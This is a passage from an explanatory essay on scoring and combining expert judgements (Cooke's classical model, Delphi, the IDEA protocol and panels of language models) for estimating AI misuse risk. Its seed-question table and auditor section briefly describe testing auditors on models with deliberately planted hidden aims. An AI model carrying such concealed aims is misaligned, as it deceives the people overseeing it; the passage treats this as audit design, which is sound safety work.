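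Researchers have compared the index with accuracy on tasks that have right answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the rank correlation between the two was 0.46. Among 12 golfers putting at targets, it was 0.68, although the index used only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was. Agreement with the group's average tracked the golfers' accuracy even more closely (0.89), but it is a good guide only when the group is roughly right.

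A study of pilots found that flight experience was unrelated to the index. More flying may not improve the judgement the study measured, or the index may miss what pilots learn from flying. We can't tell from the index which explanation is right, but the result is another reason not to treat years of practice as a measure of skill.

A high index doesn't show that a grader is judging the right thing. Someone who always gives longer plans higher marks will also discriminate well and score consistently. A program that scores plans by word count would have an infinite index, because it gives a plan the same score every time and so has zero inconsistency. A developer can check for this by including copies of some plans padded with text that adds nothing of substance. If a grader scores the padded copies higher, and by more than their repeat scores usually differ, the grader is rewarding length.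 The index is therefore most useful for ruling people out, since a grader who can't reproduce their own scores isn't measuring anything reliably, whatever their qualifications.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to score experts on questions with known answers and to give the better ones more say. Analysts have used his "classical model" for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

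1. An analyst collects seed questions from the experts' field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
3. The analyst scores the expert's calibration by checking where the true answers fell.
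4. The analyst also scores information, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. The expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the question that has no answer.

Calibration is the hardest of these to achieve. An expert's low and high estimates for each question form a 90% range, so about nine of every ten ranges should contain the true answer. If only four of ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly only about 15 times in 100,000.

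The full formula also takes account of which side the answers fell on. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives it as

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of seed questions. The sum covers the four intervals that the three estimates create, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). D is zero when the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance.

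In this invented example, two experts each answered ten seed questions. The second expert's ranges were about half as wide as the first's, which roughly doubles the information score.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below the low estimate | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high estimate | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
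| Information | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration × information | 0.83 | 0.0036 |

The second expert's ranges contain four of the ten answers. The score of 0.0018 is less extreme than 15 in 100,000 because the formula also counts other kinds of failure, such as ten answers that all fall just above the middle estimate, and is only approximate with so few questions. Even without a cut-off, the first expert would get more than 99% of the weight, because the second expert's narrow ranges don't make up for missing so many answers.

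Real experts are often poorly calibrated. Of 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006, only 140 reached a calibration score of 0.05, although most panels included one or two who did. The best and worst scores in a panel generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000. Cooke writes in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

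### Should better scores earn more weight?

The alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which needs no seed questions and avoids offending anyone. Analysts can compare the two approaches by calculating performance weights from some of the seed questions and testing both combined forecasts on the rest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) did this with the 49 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them, on a score that multiplies calibration by information.

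Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times and scored the shuffled panels. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration score would be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies. It was in the top 5% in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

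Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) objected that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform.

On the held-out seed questions, equal weights were slightly better calibrated than performance weights, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights scored better overall because they gave much narrower ranges. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards might reasonably prefer the wider range if it is more likely to contain the true value.

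Earlier tests also had mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes one in which performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, and another, of 40 studies, that found no significant difference. These tests removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Colson and Cooke consider this unfair. The method always gives too much weight to whoever did worst on the missing question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. But if we remove one of the tails, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of being tails.

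The objection is sound, but removing more seed questions makes the weights unstable because fewer seeds are left to base them on. In a study of melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every set of 13 of the 16 seeds. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which seeds were left out.

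Weights also can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined where the true answers fell within each expert's distribution. In the ice-sheet study, differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation in where they fell, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On two questions, the truth was near or above the top of almost everyone's range. Nane and Cooke also say that ten seed questions can detect only large differences between experts, though such differences are common.

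Much of the benefit seems to come simply from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, and the right answer was 200. The median of their combined distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights, because a few very high guesses no longer dominated the result.

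Across 570 forecasts, averaging experts' middle estimates produced a typical error 1.46 times that of combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times that of combining them with performance weights. The error with equal weights was therefore only about 1.13 times the error with performance weights. Cooke (2026) warns in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' single-number forecasts contain such extreme errors that including more of them may not bring the average closer to the truth.

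Cooke invented the model and co-wrote most of the evidence for it, but the data are public, so others can check them. For a developer with six experts and ten seed questions, I expect the safest use of the scores is to drop anyone who is severely overconfident and weight the others equally.

### Delphi and IDEA

Experts also disagree because they know different facts or have understood a question differently, and scoring them separately doesn't resolve those differences. RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without the loudest person dominating. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates converge or the facilitator stops it.

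Converging isn't the same as becoming more accurate. Delphi also makes it hard to clear up misunderstandings, because the experts never talk directly. The IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues used for their estimates of cyber risk, tries to fix both problems. Its name stands for four steps:

- **Investigate:** each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate.
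- **Discuss:** the experts see everyone's estimates and talk about why they differ, with a facilitator.
- **Estimate:** each expert privately gives a second set of numbers, with no obligation to agree.
- **Aggregate:** the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested the protocol in a four-year forecasting tournament about world events (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). The 150 participants worked in groups of about ten. Most of those who changed their estimates after discussion moved towards what later happened. However, no control group made second estimates without a discussion, so thinking again might have helped as much. People who posted more comments and links were more accurate, but they may have been keener to begin with.

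Discussion also made people give narrower ranges. However, among participants who answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found no clear relationship between the width of a person's ranges and that person's accuracy, so a panel that is more confident after a workshop isn't necessarily more accurate.

From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best performers in a group together without telling them. That group did better than the others each year, though the difference was not significant in the year for which Hanea and colleagues report a test. Applying Cooke's weights within the group improved its results slightly further, but again not significantly. Both results are consistent with Cooke's data but add little evidence.

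### Using models as the experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, by which time a developer may have released another model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate with reasons, another copy summarises the responses without attributing them, and the panel revises its estimates.

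Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They gave a panel the scores of various AI agents on a hacking benchmark, but held back one score and asked the panel to estimate it. On three benchmarks, panels made from GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were relying on what they knew about the agents.

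This is good evidence that models can fill a gap in a table of scores. Estimating how much damage criminals will do is a much less familiar kind of question, with no neighbouring answers to work from. The panels were also overconfident, as people usually are. The true score fell within the panelists' ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, SaferAI's malware pilot, two groups of specialists had disagreed by about 17 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of the more worried group. Nobody knows which human group was right, so this doesn't show that the panel was right. Both models' middle estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts'.

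The models' written reasons also exposed an ambiguous question. In a ransomware study, the models estimated much lower ransom payments than the specialists did. The question was about the size of a payment once a victim pays, but most of the model panelists had multiplied the briefing's average payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the specialists' median. A developer could use a model panel to find ambiguities like this before paying human experts.

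The greatest danger is that the panelists make the same errors. First estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same persona ran on different models. After the panelists saw the summary, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. A developer who used only one model would see its five personas nearly agree, and might never learn that the five personas on another model had agreed on a different estimate.

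Suppose five estimators are equally accurate. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 8%. Human experts who trained in the same laboratories also have correlated errors, but a developer can't easily find out how strong the correlation is, whereas it can compare models from several companies in an afternoon. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models, and the spread of estimates in the first round, as better signs of uncertainty than the spread at the end.

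### Seed questions for AI evaluators

Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the experiment that would answer the real question if it were possible, then looking for similar experiments that have been done but not published. They found this requires deep knowledge of the subject, so a developer will need one domain expert to help write the test and others to take it. The table lists possible seeds for five of the jobs that experts do.

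| Job | Seed questions | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Results of finished, unpublished uplift trials | Whether the ranges contain the results, and how wide they are |
| Grader | Harmless protocols that a laboratory has run, including repeats, padded copies and deliberately flawed versions | Consistency, missed faults and false alarms |
| Auditor | Models with planted aims, mixed with harmless ones | The probability the auditor gives each model of hiding something |
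| Prober | A model and a weakened copy, unlabelled | Whether the ratings tell them apart |
| Threshold judge | The file from a past evaluation, with the uplift result removed | The predicted uplift |

Forecasters need seed questions from several trials. Someone who overrates novices will probably guess too high on every task in the same trial, so the organisers may learn little more from five questions about that trial than from one. Cooke's calibration formula assumes the questions are independent, so it would count that one mistake as five. The organisers should also score the forecasts with and without the model separately.

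To test graders, a laboratory should run both the flawed and the sound protocols, because a change that looks fatal on paper may not matter in practice. The developer then has to count false alarms as well as missed faults, because a grader who rejects 11 of 12 flawed protocols isn't much use if they also reject 10 of 12 sound ones.

If graders give probabilities, the choice of scoring rule matters too. Nane and Cooke describe two hypothetical weather forecasters who each use the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, for 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days given a probability below 50% and on 99% of the days given a higher one. The second gets the better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34), which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

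Nane and Cooke present this as a flaw in the Brier score, because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But I would rather have the second forecaster grade protocols, because any protocol they rated above 50% would almost certainly work. A developer who had seen the seed results would know to read "55%" that way. Calibration matters more when a forecaster's probabilities go straight into a risk estimate with nobody to correct them.

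Auditors need to be tested on many more models than exercises have used so far. An auditor who classifies five out of five models correctly, as Anthropic's Sam Bowman did, could have a true success rate as low as 55% per model (the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound). Classifying twenty out of twenty correctly would raise that bound to 86%. The developer should plant the aims in several ways, or auditors may learn to recognise the training method instead of the aim. It should also not tell auditors how many models are harmless.

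A developer can also give any of these tests to a language model, and can ask it hundreds of questions instead of ten. The developer then has to be sure that the answers weren't in the model's training data, which is one more reason to use unpublished results.

### Does skill on the seeds carry over?

All of this assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real question, and they may not. A seed question has to be about something that somebody could measure, but the developer needs the expert because nobody can measure the answer to the real question. The two may therefore differ in ways that matter. For example, a seed question about novices in a laboratory involves no police and no attacker who hides, adapts or gives up. An expert could predict laboratory results very well and know nothing about how many people want to use them.

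The evidence for Cooke's model doesn't answer this objection. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely observe the quantities they want to know, so nearly all the tests use some seeds to predict others. Cooke and colleagues accept that the results might not extend to the real questions if something particular to the seeds caused the differences between experts. Their shuffling test makes luck an unlikely explanation for those differences, but it also uses only seeds. The tournament results show skill lasting from one year to the next, but the questions were much the same kind each year.

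Some skill probably doesn't transfer from one kind of question to another. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and the superforecasters who came closest on the novice trial belong to a group that has badly underestimated AI progress. If the wrong people score best on the seed questions, weighting experts by their scores could produce a worse forecast than weighting them equally, and the developer would trust that forecast more because the panel had been tested.

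Breaking the question into parts makes the lack of an answer key less of a problem. The yearly chance of an attack depends on how many people would attempt one, how many of them could do the laboratory work, and how often the authorities would stop them. A developer can write seed questions (ones with known answers) that closely match the laboratory work, and can use records of past plots to write rougher ones about the authorities. It could then weight experts by their scores on the seed questions for the laboratory estimate, and weight them equally for the number of attackers, where it has almost nothing to test them on.

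The developer could also measure how quickly graders' skill declines as the questions become less like the first set. Graders might first assess protocols for growing a virus that infects bacteria, then protocols for growing a harmless virus in human cells, and then written accounts of old industrial accidents with the endings removed. If the best graders on the first set are still the best on the third, the developer has some reason to trust that ranking of graders when they assess a plan that nobody will test. If the ranking has already changed by the second set, the developer should go back to giving every grader's judgment equal weight.
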